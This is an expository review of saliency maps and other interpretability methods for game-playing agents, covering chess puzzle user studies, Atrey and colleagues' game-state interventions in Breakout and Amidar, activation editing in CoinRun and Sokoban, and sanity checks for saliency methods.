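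If the table is right, the maps may have drawn attention to valuable pieces instead of useful ones. Losing a queen lowers the score of almost any move, so object saliency will tend to make queens bright. A player who takes that as a hint may spend time looking for queen moves when the solution is a bishop move. Researchers could test this by checking whether wrong answers tended to involve the brightest pieces, but the paper reports only the totals.

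The paper's introduction also reports that SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25 per cent and cut the time by 31 per cent "over existing approaches", but neither figure follows from the table. Compared with Greydanus and colleagues' maps, SARFA raised accuracy by 32 percentage points and cut the time by 6 per cent. Compared with Iyer and colleagues' maps, the figures are 48 points and 34 per cent.

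### How reliable is the difference?

Puri and colleagues report no significance test and leave out details needed to judge the strength of the evidence. Forty players and 15 puzzles make 600 attempts, or about 150 per condition if split evenly. If all the attempts were independent, SARFA's 16-point advantage over no map would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 26 points and a p-value of about 0.004.

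But the attempts weren't independent, because each player solved several puzzles. If each player saw only one kind of map, each condition had just ten players, and differences in their strength could matter a lot. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 2000 has an expected score of 76 per cent against an opponent rated 1800, and a player rated 1600 has 24 per cent. If puzzle ratings work roughly the same way, a few more strong players in one group could produce much of a 16-point gap.

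If the kind of map varied from puzzle to puzzle instead, some maps may have been paired with easier puzzles. A good design would rotate the maps so that every puzzle appeared equally often in each condition and every player saw all four conditions. The researchers may have done this, but the paper doesn't say so. It also gives two sources for the puzzles, Chess.com in the main text and Lichess in the appendix. These sites calculate their ratings separately, which makes it harder to judge how difficult the puzzles were for these players.

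### A map that knows the answer

Like the *Ms. Pac-Man* maps, a SARFA map can be made only if the chosen move is already known. In a puzzle, a strong engine's choice is almost certain to be the solution. The players with SARFA maps therefore had information derived from the answer that the players without maps lacked.

In one of the paper's illustrations, White's best move is to sacrifice the queen by capturing a pawn on h7. Black's king has to take the queen, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h5 while a white bishop guards the king's escape square. The map highlights the queen, the rook and the bishop. Someone who knows that the puzzle has a winning move and that it involves those three pieces has far fewer moves to consider.

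A saliency map could plausibly help players just by pointing them to the right part of the board. *Effect of Visual Attention on the Outcome of a Chess Game* found that successful puzzle solvers tend to look at critical areas of the board. A map that highlights those areas may direct weaker players' attention to places stronger players find on their own. To test whether SARFA does more than direct attention, researchers could compare it with a plain hint, such as a circle around the piece to move.

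The maps could still be useful as automatically generated hints, like those a chess coach gives. However, the number of puzzles solved measures how well the hints work, not how well people understand the engine. Somebody could solve all 15 puzzles with the maps and still not know how the engine chooses its moves or where it tends to go wrong.

The engine, Stockfish 10, also differed from the agents in the other studies. It looks ahead through possible continuations and scores the resulting positions with hand-written rules. It isn't a neural network and didn't learn by reinforcement. Puri and colleagues drew maps for two deep reinforcement learning agents, LeelaZero and MiniGo, but only as illustrations, so the puzzle results are not direct evidence about such agents.

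Because this engine is so strong, the map may reflect the position more than how the engine works. If the bishop move fails without the knight, any good engine will find that out by looking a few moves ahead. A test of whether people understand a particular agent would need positions where the agent doesn't choose the best move. Researchers could show people maps from a flawed engine and ask them to predict its next mistake.

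### Solving with help and learning from it

Later chess experiments show why success with help is weak evidence of understanding. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to solve up to ten practice puzzles and then up to five test puzzles without help. During practice, an assistant recommended the correct move after a mistake. One group had only the recommendation. Another also had an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third had a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". (A fork is an attack on two pieces at once.)

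Their score rewarded solving a puzzle quickly and in few moves.

| Explanation | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

The group with empty explanations did best during practice and worst in the test. It did significantly better than the group without explanations during practice (p = 0.024) and significantly worse than the group with useful explanations in the test (p = 0.024). The group with useful explanations did not do significantly better than the group without explanations. All three groups gave similar satisfaction ratings, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown which explanations taught people anything.

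The test result is less secure than it would seem from its p-value. Shymanski and colleagues excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts because people had not finished them, had taken over five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. These are reasonable signs of carelessness, but we would also expect them from someone who hadn't learned the tactic. Still, the design tests whether SARFA maps teach players something about chess, a question that Puri and colleagues left open. If they do, players who saw the maps should do better on new puzzles after the maps are removed.

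A longer experiment found that easy access to answers can limit how much people improve. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes a 12-week trial with more than 200 chess-club students, all of whom received automatic alerts when a position contained an important opportunity. Some could also press a button to reveal the best move. The students with the button improved by 30 per cent, and those without it by 64 per cent. A saliency map reveals less than the button but more than the alert, so the trial doesn't show whether maps would help or hinder learning.

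The engine's best move may not be the most useful hint, because it assumes near-perfect play afterwards, which weaker players may not manage. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) trained a model on human games to estimate how well players of a given rating would do after each move. In a study with 20 players and 600 games, help based on this model significantly improved the results of low- and mid-level players, and matched help from Stockfish for strong players. Even a perfectly accurate map of why Stockfish prefers a move could therefore steer a beginner into a position they can't handle.

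### Agreement with chess experts

Puri and colleagues also compared the maps directly with human judgement. They asked three experts rated above 2200 to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and labelled each piece by majority vote. SARFA matched these labels better than the two older methods did, with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement.

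The researchers used the same puzzles to compare different versions of the formula. The harmonic mean of its two parts did better than either part alone, and better than their ordinary average, geometric mean or minimum. This supports the design, although 0.92 may be slightly too high if they used this comparison to choose the formula. They also removed a random unimportant piece from each position, and the figure stayed at 0.92, so the agreement doesn't depend on irrelevant details of the board.

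The labels show which pieces the experts considered important for the correct move, though the page that accompanies them, *Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020), describes them more loosely as showing what experts pay attention to. Nobody asked the experts what influenced Stockfish's choice of move, and they could hardly have known.

Agreement with these labels is therefore different from faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what drives the agent's choices. If Stockfish prefers a move because of a distant pawn that becomes decisive eight moves later, and the experts overlook that pawn, a faithful map would highlight it and score lower as a result. A program that highlighted pieces according to a chess textbook could score well without using Stockfish. The labels are a sensible test for a teaching tool, which should point out what a good player would notice.

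### What removing one piece can miss

SARFA can't highlight an empty square, although an open line or a vacant escape square is often the reason for a move. It also can't score the kings, because a position without a king is illegal. Because it removes one piece at a time, it can miss pieces that do the same job. If two knights guard b6, removing either one leaves the square protected, so both may look unimportant even though the move depends on having at least one of them.

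Later methods address some of these gaps. *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations*, a thesis that used 102 puzzles, moves pieces to other squares as well as removing them, so it can also score the king. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) removes pieces in many combinations and averages each piece's effect, using a method from game theory called Shapley values. In one even position with two white rooks against a black queen, each rook adds 28 percentage points to White's chance of winning and the queen subtracts 56.

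These numbers explain the engine's evaluation of the position rather than its choice of move, a distinction that SARFA was meant to draw. Spinnato suggests that the maps could help people solve puzzles by showing which pieces contribute little, but supports this with example positions rather than results from players.

### Later tests with chess and Go players

The experiment with 40 players still appears to be the only one to test saliency maps on people solving chess puzzles, and no comparable experiment seems to exist for Go. Recent studies of both games have mostly turned to explanations in words. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) had more than twenty amateur Go players rate the accuracy of a language model's comments on positions. These ratings measure how accurate the comments seem to amateurs, not whether they improve the amateurs' play.

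Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked 15 titled chess players to choose between two written explanations of why one position was better than another. One came from asking a language model directly. The other came from the researchers' method, which has the model propose general chess ideas, such as a trapped bishop, and keeps those that occur more often in winning positions than in losing ones. Over 232 choices, the players preferred the method's explanations 59.9 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.5 to 70.9 per cent, so they may have had no real preference.

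The preference rose to 74.6 per cent on questions where the players were unanimous, but some rise was to be expected, because if each player independently has a 60 per cent chance of preferring one explanation, two players who agree will have chosen it 69 per cent of the time. Press and Golubev also score explanations by whether the ideas in them distinguish good positions from bad ones in new lines of play. They state that this score does not measure whether the explanations reproduce the engine's internal reasoning.

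## Do the maps show what drives the agent's choices?

Researchers in the user studies usually scored people's explanations against a key they had written or against the opinions of experts. Neither can establish what an agent responds to. Researchers can only find that out by changing what the agent supposedly relies on and seeing whether it plays differently. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) ran such experiments on two Atari games in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, after a survey showed them that other researchers rarely did.

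### Forty-six claims from eleven papers

Of the 90 papers in their survey, 11 used saliency maps as evidence about how an agent behaves. These 11 papers made 46 claims, and in every one they took the bright areas to be where the agent was focusing, much as the tutorial for the tank game compared the maps to the AI's eyeballs. In 40 of the claims, they also proposed what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did. Only three claims came with any further experiment.

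Some of the claims would be hard to test. In the racing game *Enduro*, the highlighting on one agent's map shifted from the cars to the counter of cars still to pass, and the researchers wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance". In *Seaquest*, a map highlighted a diver that the agent then shot at, supposedly because the agent had "misunderstood" the diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues could not see what observation would disprove a claim about misunderstanding.

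The evidence supported the three tested claims. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a *Ms. Pac-Man* agent had memorized its routes, so they put an extra pellet beside a path it had followed in training. The agent left the pellet and stayed on the old path. They also turned a formation of *Space Invaders* ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left edge as before and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues thought that a *Seaquest* agent had not learned that it needed to surface for oxygen. They watched several more games and found that it died mostly of suffocation.

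The percentages describe the habits of a few research groups. One paper supplied 17 of the 46 claims, and Greydanus and colleagues supplied another eight. It is fair to criticize the field because so few researchers tested their claims, but the untested claims aren't necessarily false.

### From a bright patch to an account of the agent

A saliency map supports a statement about local sensitivity in one frame, such as "blurring this patch changes the logits by this much". The statement "the agent aims at tunnels" is instead a semantic explanation, because it uses a concept from a person's description of the game and has implications for frames that nobody has looked at yet.

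Several semantic explanations can fit the same bright patch, such as a patch around a gap at the left of the wall in a Breakout agent's map.

| What the agent may have learned | Map after the gap moves to the right |
|---|---|
| Any gap in the wall is a good target | Bright around the gap in its new place |
| A gap on the left is a good target | Dim around the gap |
| The left of the wall matters, with or without a gap | Still bright on the left |

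The original map cannot distinguish between these explanations, however accurate it is. Moving the gap can.

Atrey and colleagues recommend that researchers state their claims in a standard form: X is salient, so the agent has learned R, which results in behaviour B. For the tunnel, the claim would be that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which results in it steering the ball there. A claim in this form implies what should stay true when the game changes, so experiments can show whether it is false.

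### Changing the game instead of the picture

Perturbation methods alter the network's input image but not the game itself. Blurring the ball in Breakout, for example, leaves the ball where it was in the game. The network never trained on blurred images, so its response to them may not reliably show how it handles ordinary ones.

Atrey and colleagues instead changed the game state (the stored positions, bricks and scores from which the game draws the screen). They used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games that gives researchers access to these values. If researchers move the ball, the game draws a normal ball in the new place. The agent can play on, so researchers can observe its behaviour as well as its map.

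They sort changes to a game image into three kinds:

- A distortion changes the pixels but not the game state or anything a player would have a name for. Most saliency methods produce distortions.
- A semantics-preserving change alters the game state but keeps the concept under test. Mirroring the wall in Breakout, for example, leaves the tunnel a tunnel.
- A "fat-hand" change alters the concept under test along with other things. Moving the player to a new position changes its distance from every enemy at once.

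Their test assumes that a trained network is fixed, so if a bright spot reflects a concept the network has learned, the spot should follow that concept around the screen. They trained agents on Breakout and on a maze game called *Amidar*, using the actor-critic method A2C, and made gradient, perturbation and object saliency maps for each agent. To measure an object's salience, they averaged the map's values over a box around it.

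### A tunnel that moves

The Breakout test started from a frame in which the saliency map was bright around a tunnel in the wall. The researchers mirrored the wall, first alone and then together with the ball and paddle, and the same bright pattern did not reappear around the tunnel in either case. When they slid the wall sideways instead, the map around the tunnel became dimmer as the tunnel moved left and brighter as it moved right. The paddle was on the right in this frame, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and the brightness still depended on the tunnel's position. They concluded that the bright spot was due to the tunnel's location and not just its presence.

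They show only example frames, not an average over many frames, so it is unclear how typical the result is. The evidence also leaves out half of the claim, that the agent steers the ball towards the tunnel, because they don't report where the agent sent the ball after the tunnel had moved. An agent that aimed at every gap might still have a dim map in some frames, for instance if the ball was already on course and the agent had nothing to adjust. Letting the agent play on from a few hundred altered frames and recording where the ball struck the wall would have tested the claim more directly.

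### A false score

In *Amidar*, the player tries to cover all the passages of a board while avoiding enemies. The agent's maps were often as bright on the displayed score as on the player's character. The game is deterministic, so the same moves always have the same results, and an agent could use the score to decide when to make a move, such as turning left at 60 points. Atrey and colleagues therefore tested the claim that the agent used the score to navigate the board.

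They replaced the displayed score with a false one in four ways and averaged the first 1,000 steps of play over 50 runs. The agent performed worse in every case, by differing amounts, usually because it died early. Yet the score's brightness on the map stayed very close to what it was in normal play. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in the score's object saliency.

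| Displayed score | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | < 0.001 |
| Changed to a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | < 0.001 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| Started at 3,000 and reduced at every step | 0.119 | < 0.001 |

Even the largest of these correlations accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation. The paper's text reports that only one of the four is statistically significant, but its table shows three. This discrepancy matters little, because the p-values appear to treat 1,000 consecutive steps as independent observations, which they are not. The method could also have produced some correlation by itself. After an agent died, the researchers set the saliency to zero and held the reward at its last value, so an early death lowered both. The other kinds of map gave similar results, with correlations between −0.10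 and −0.02 for perturbation maps and between 0.26 and 0.29 for gradient maps under three of the changes.

Atrey and colleagues correctly infer that saliency does not determine behaviour, since quite different results occurred with nearly the same saliency. But the experiment also supports the maps in one respect. The maps marked the displayed score as important, and tampering with the score damaged the agent's play, so anyone who had concluded from the maps that the agent's play depended on the score would have been right.

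Object saliency measures how much the agent's output would change if the score disappeared, regardless of whether the score is true. The agent can rely just as heavily on a false score, so the steady brightness is not a fault in the maps either.

It is unclear how the agent used the score. It may have used the score as a bookmark, or it may have played badly because the screens were unfamiliar, such as one showing 3,000 points at the start of a game. The bookmark explanation leads to a more specific prediction, which the researchers could have tested. If the agent normally turns left at 60 points, then showing 60 when it is elsewhere on the board should make it try to turn left there.

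### Enemies near and far

Atrey and colleagues also noticed that enemies in *Amidar* seemed brighter on the saliency maps when they were close to the player. The obvious explanation is that the agent has learned to spot and avoid nearby enemies. To check this, they correlated each of the five enemies' distance from the player with its saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. They then moved salient enemies closer to or further from the player and measured the saliency again. A negative correlation means that closer enemies were brighter.

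| Enemy | Object maps, ordinary play | Object maps, enemy moved | Perturbation maps, ordinary play | Perturbation maps, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

(The figure of −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.03, which would fit its p-value of 0.35.)

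The impression that closer enemies were brighter was mostly wrong for the object maps. It held for enemy 4, but enemy 3 tended to be brighter when it was further away. The impression was right for the perturbation maps, where all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were close. Correlations that consistent would almost never arise by chance.

But when the researchers moved the enemies, the relationship between distance and saliency nearly disappeared on both kinds of map. The one exception was enemy 1 on the perturbation maps (p = 0.01), for which they had the most data. Distance itself therefore seems to have had little effect on saliency. Enemies may tend to come close in situations where the agent's output is sensitive to them for some other reason. Watching ordinary games would not reveal this, because the distance and the situation change together.

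The experiment doesn't show that the agent was bad at avoiding enemies, since the researchers did not count collisions. Their measure of distance also ignored the layout of the board. An enemy two steps away in a separate passage may be less dangerous than one five steps away in the same passage, so an agent that responded to danger might barely respond to distance.

### How far the argument goes

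Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, good for suggesting hypotheses, and not an explanatory one. The three cases support this as advice. They don't show that the maps misreport the network's local sensitivity, which the experiments never checked. (Tests on networks with scrambled weights, such as those of Huber and colleagues, address that separate question.)

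The argument depends on the maps representing the network reasonably accurately. If they were noise, the dimming of the moved tunnel would not be evidence about what the agent had learned.

The maps may even have been entirely accurate about the tunnel. Breakout always begins with the same wall, and an agent that usually digs in one place will seldom see a tunnel anywhere else, so training gives it no reason to learn a concept of tunnels that is independent of position. Such an agent would not be aiming at tunnels in general, but it could still be aiming at the gap it usually makes. A human player would naturally describe this as aiming at tunnels, and Atrey and colleagues suspect that researchers do the same. They warn that people expect bright regions to match objects they can name, and the relations between those regions to match strategies they would recognize.

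The evidence also covers only two games and one training method, and none of the agents had a memory of earlier play. The researchers chose claims about behaviour that struck them as atypical, interesting or popular, so the three cases can't be used to estimate how many of the 46 published claims would fail. They describe their choice of agent as arbitrary and present the work mainly as a method.

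### Does the Pong agent ignore the ball?

In one of the 46 claims, Greydanus and colleagues suggested that their Pong agent paid little attention to the ball and had overfit to its opponent. In the form that Atrey and colleagues recommend, the claim would be that the agent's paddle is salient and the ball is not, so the agent has learned a fixed routine, which results in its winning shot. But an agent that had tracked the ball and remembered its course could have the same map.

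Changing the game could show whether the agent tracks the ball or follows a fixed routine. Researchers could alter the ball's direction once, just after the opponent hits it, and let play continue. An agent with a fixed routine would move its paddle to the usual place and miss, while an agent that tracked the ball would correct its course within a few frames. One change per game would be best, because Atrey and colleagues caution that repeated changes would not work well on agents with memory. Greydanus and colleagues report no such test.

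Their next observation shows how easy it is to find an explanation for any map. After the agent had hit its winning shot, the map centred on the ball. They wrote that this made sense because neither paddle could now affect the outcome. But if the agent's actions no longer mattered, its output was most sensitive to the ball when the ball was irrelevant to its choice. A simpler possible explanation is that all the actions were equally good at such moments, so training never required the output to be steady.

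In later experiments with other Pong agents, Delfosse and colleagues found that the agents' play collapsed when the opponent's paddle was invisible. Hiding the paddle also makes the screen look unfamiliar, which could have caused some of the collapse. They therefore also tested the agents against a "lazy" opponent, which stays still after returning the ball. Blüml and colleagues explain that the original game's code is not public, so their program reads the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball is heading for the agent, the program overwrites the opponent's height with its previous value. Each frame looks normal, but the opponent's paddle no longer reveals the ball's height. The agents' performance fell in this version too.

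Those agents saw only the last four frames, so their failure doesn't show what an agent with a longer memory had learned. But the opponent's behavior seems to shape what Pong agents learn. In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), agents that trained against an opponent that always followed the ball appeared to use the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position. When the opponent moved at random while the ball was travelling away from it, the game was much harder for the agent, which had not scored above 15 points after 10,000 rounds of training.

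### Game changes on a larger scale

Blüml and colleagues applied the same approach to 17 Atari games in 2025, with about 30 variations meant to be no harder than the originals. In one version of *Freeway*, the cars stand still, so crossing the road is trivial. In a version of *Space Invaders*, the shields are one or three pixels further to the right, which many players would not notice. To confirm that such changes don't trouble people, they had 128 participants play 15 games in both the original and an altered version. Every type of agent they tested did significantly worse on the variations overall. IMPALA, a type with a more elaborate network, still averaged above human experts.

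This evidence covers much more than two games and one training method, but it concerns scores, not saliency. It suggests that people should be slow to credit an agent with a general skill just because its saliency map looks sensible. It doesn't test whether any particular map was misleading, and a lower score alone doesn't show what the agent had been relying on.

Altering the game may be the only way to demonstrate such shortcuts explicitly, as Blüml and colleagues argue, but researchers first need a reason to suspect one. Delfosse and colleagues began to suspect the Pong shortcut when they read the rules of a more transparent agent, and a saliency map can also raise a suspicion. Such suspicions have become easy to test. *JAXtari* (2026), a collection of modifiable Atari games, includes ready-made versions of Pong in which the opponent is lazy, moves at random or stands in a different place.

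*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* is almost a reply to Atrey and colleagues. It accepts that researchers have rarely tested their interpretations, and tries to make saliency a systematic measurement by tracking it during training. Its colour changes in Breakout were the kind of check Atrey and colleagues had asked for. Other researchers have moved away from the maps. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a map covers only the current state, although the agent may act because of its plan or current goal. To test a claim about a plan, researchers need to find the plan inside the network and change it there.

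### Blinding an agent to one kind of hazard

A network represents each screen internally as lists of numbers called activations. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses these to study an agent trained on the platform game *CoinRun*. The player dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin, and the game generates a new layout for every level.

They first measured how much the activations in one middle layer contributed to the agent's value estimate and grouped the contributions into a few patterns. One pattern responded to buzzsaws, another to coins, and another to enemies moving left. The resulting display resembles a saliency map in which each kind of object has its own colour.

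They then tested these labels by editing the network so that later layers could no longer receive a chosen pattern. If $a$ is the list of activations at one place on the screen and $v$ is the pattern, the edit replaces $a$ with

$$a' = a - \frac{v \cdot a}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

which subtracts whatever part of $a$ lies along $v$. For example, if $v$ is (1, 0) and $a$ is (3, 2), the later layers receive (0, 2). If the pattern really carried the information about buzzsaws, the edited agent should run into them more often and otherwise play as before. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by the cause of the failure.

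| Agent | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw pattern removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

The buzzsaw edit made failures caused by buzzsaws about 34 times as common without increasing failures from other causes. The second edit was less specific, since deaths from enemies moving right also rose, though some of these may have occurred because enemies can change direction.

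The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent failed 32.20 per cent of levels because of them, compared with 12.76 per cent for the edited agent. The network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the researchers' display had not shown. The pattern was therefore part of what drove the agent's choices, and the experiment gives a rough idea of how large a part.

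Knowing what a pattern does can also make a claim about "misunderstanding" testable. At one point, the agent's estimated chance of finishing the level dropped from 94 to 85 per cent for a single step. The display attributed the drop mainly to the buzzsaw pattern, which had responded to the agent's own grey-blue figure crouching against a mottled background. The claim that the agent mistook itself for a buzzsaw is a specific claim about that pattern, and the editing experiment provides independent evidence of what the pattern does.

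This approach may not work as well on Breakout. Hilton and colleagues trained other agents on smaller sets of *CoinRun* levels. On average, two researchers judged 20 per cent of the patterns interpretable for agents trained on 100 levels and 84 per cent for agents trained on 100,000. Hilton and colleagues suggest that a network develops general, recognizable features only if its training is varied enough, but they call this hypothesis highly unproven and the ratings subjective. If it is correct, an agent that always faces the same wall may have no feature for tunnels that anyone could find or remove.

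### Redirecting a plan in Sokoban

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent seemed to plan its moves, although nobody had built a planning procedure into it. The researchers decided against using saliency maps, citing Atrey and colleagues' point that these can depend on subjective interpretation.

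The agent's memory has a separate list of 32 activations for each square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from this list whether the agent would later step onto the square or push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Their predictions for all the squares, taken together, showed a route that the agent had not yet taken.

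A successful probe shows that information is present in the network. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) emphasizes that only changing the activations can show whether the network uses that information. Similarly, a bright spot on a saliency map does not by itself explain the agent's behaviour.

Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result. The agent normally took the short one. For each possible answer, a probe has a list of weights $w$, which they added to the activations $g$ of a square:

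$$g' = g + w$$

They added the weights for "never" on the squares of the short route, and the weights for the direction leading along the long route at its start. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random weights of similar size. There were 200 levels of each type, and the table shows the percentage of successes for each of the network's three layers.

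| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, probe weights | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's own route, random weights | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Route of a box, probe weights | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Route of a box, random weights | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

After the change, the agent carried out a different plan, chosen by the researchers, and still solved the puzzle, whereas the *Amidar* agent just played worse with a false score. The switch to the chosen plan is much stronger evidence that the activations represent a plan than a drop in performance would be.

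The random weights also succeeded fairly often, perhaps because any disturbance along the short route can be enough to divert the agent when there is only one other route. Results varied widely between sets of random weights, so the comparison is least reliable for boxes in the first layer. The levels were also designed to have two clear routes, and ordinary levels may offer less obvious alternatives.

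Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a similar Sokoban agent without using probes. They found that individual channels, each a grid of activations covering the board, represented directions of movement. High activation on a square in a "right" channel meant that the agent would push a box right from there. They labelled 59 of the 96 channels as carrying the plan. Erasing what these channels had stored at each step, so that they could not carry information forward, reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of plan channels does not fully explain the difference.

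They also edited the channels to make the agent choose a different next move. This worked 86.3 per cent of the time with the channels for boxes, but only 53.2 per cent with those for the agent's own movement, which matter only when it isn't pushing a box. Understanding the mechanism also let them extend it. The agent had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after they made the connections that lengthen a planned path 1.4 times as strong.

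Like blurring a screen, changing activations can put the network into a state that never occurs in play. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning, therefore used six kinds of change, noting that the choice of replacement activations can alter the conclusion. Results may also depend on the situations tested. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found that the chess network Leela processed information about moves up to seven ahead, but that the importance of those future moves varied greatly between sets of puzzles.

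Even a mechanism that passes these tests may not determine what the agent does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that preferences the chess network learned in training can override its look-ahead. A researcher could correctly identify the part of the network that looks ahead, show that changing it affects the output, and still be wrong to say that look-ahead determined a particular move.

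## Do different saliency methods give the same answer about one agent?

Apart from the chess experiment, each of the main user studies tested only one kind of saliency map. If participants learned little, they may have struggled to use an accurate map, or the map may have been poor and another method would have produced a better one. Researchers can check a map's accuracy computationally in two ways, without anyone looking at the map.

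### Scrambling the network's weights

A saliency map can look sensible even if it depends little on the network. A program that traced the edges of objects would highlight the ball and the paddle for any Breakout agent, trained or not. To detect such maps, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones and recomputed the maps. They randomized the layers either cumulatively, starting from the output, or one at a time, leaving the others as trained.

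For a network whose output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, gradient saliency is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the map. A method that only traced edges in the input would draw the same map whatever the weights were. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the methods that failed this check included guided backpropagation, which Rosynski and colleagues had preferred for their *Seaquest* agents.

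A saliency map that stays the same when the network's weights are scrambled can't be describing what the network learned, but a map that changes may still be wrong. A program that highlighted random pixels, using the weights as its random seed, would easily pass this test. Researchers sometimes forget this. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), a study of image classifiers, takes the change in its maps after scrambling as a sign that they show what the model really sees.

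Failures are not always conclusive either. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that the result depends on the images. They made images containing two objects, only one of which determined the correct label, and both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed on these. A network with random weights may also respond strongly to conspicuous objects, and an accurate map of it would then resemble a trained network's map.

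### Uncovering the most salient pixels first

The other check tests whether the pixels that are brightest in the map have the largest effect on the output. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two forms of it in *RISE*. Deletion removes pixels from the image in order, starting with the brightest in the map, and the output should fall quickly if the map is good. Insertion starts with the whole image hidden and uncovers pixels in the same order, so the output should rise quickly.

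Suppose an agent's Q-value is 0 with the whole screen hidden and 10 with all of it visible. The ball contributes 8, the paddle 1, the bricks 1 and the background nothing. If a saliency map ranks the parts in that order, revealing them by rank gives Q-values of 0, 8, 9, 10 and 10, an average of 7.4. A map with the reverse ranking gives 0, 0, 1, 2 and 10, an average of 2.6. Researchers report the area under the curve, which is essentially this average.

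The score depends on what covers the hidden pixels. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) found that changing the covering changed both the RISE maps and the scores used to judge them. A half-covered screen is also unlike anything the network has seen, and *Poly-CAM* (2022) raises this problem for images in general.

Petsiuk and colleagues consider it an advantage that these checks leave out human judgement, while *Poly-CAM* maintains that visual assessment is still the best standard for comparing maps. The edge tracer is a good reason to side with Petsiuk and colleagues on accuracy. But their checks can't establish whether a map is readable, because they depend only on how the pixels rank in brightness. A map on which the ball is barely brighter than the background scores the same as one on which it is far brighter, though a viewer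 would interpret the two very differently.

### Five methods on four Atari agents

Huber and colleagues applied both checks in their benchmark, a separate project from the *Ms. Pac-Man* user study that Huber also led. They trained one DQN agent on each of four games: *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Space Invaders*, *Frostbite* and Breakout. They then compared five perturbation methods on 1,000 states from each game:

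- Occlusion covers one small square at a time and records the change in the Q-value of the chosen action.
- Greydanus and colleagues' method blurs one spot at a time and combines the changes in all the outputs.
- SARFA, the method from the chess experiment, favours effects that are specific to the chosen action.
- RISE covers random parts of the screen thousands of times and gives each pixel a high score if the Q-value tended to be high when that pixel was visible.
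- LIME divides the screen into patches of similar pixels, hides different combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the Q-value from which patches are visible.

Most of the maps changed substantially when the researchers scrambled the weights. The main exception was Greydanus and colleagues' method, whose maps changed relatively little when only the output layer was scrambled. This layer sets the value of each action, so a map that explains a choice should depend on it.

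Covering the spots in black instead of blurring them made little difference. Measuring only the chosen action made the maps depend far more on the output layer, so the problem is how the original formula combines the outputs. Suppose blurring the ball lowers the Q-value for left by 3 and doesn't affect the Q-value for right. If we swap the two actions' weights in the last layer, the blur lowers the Q-value for right by 3 and doesn't affect the one for left. The original formula gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(3^2 + 0^2) = 4.5$ before and after the swap, but the score for left alone drops from 3 to 0.

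This weakness probably mattered little in the 2018 survey, where students only had to notice that an agent was using the hint pixels. It would matter more to someone trying to work out why an agent went left instead of right. (The 2018 agents were also actor-critic agents, which the benchmark did not include.)

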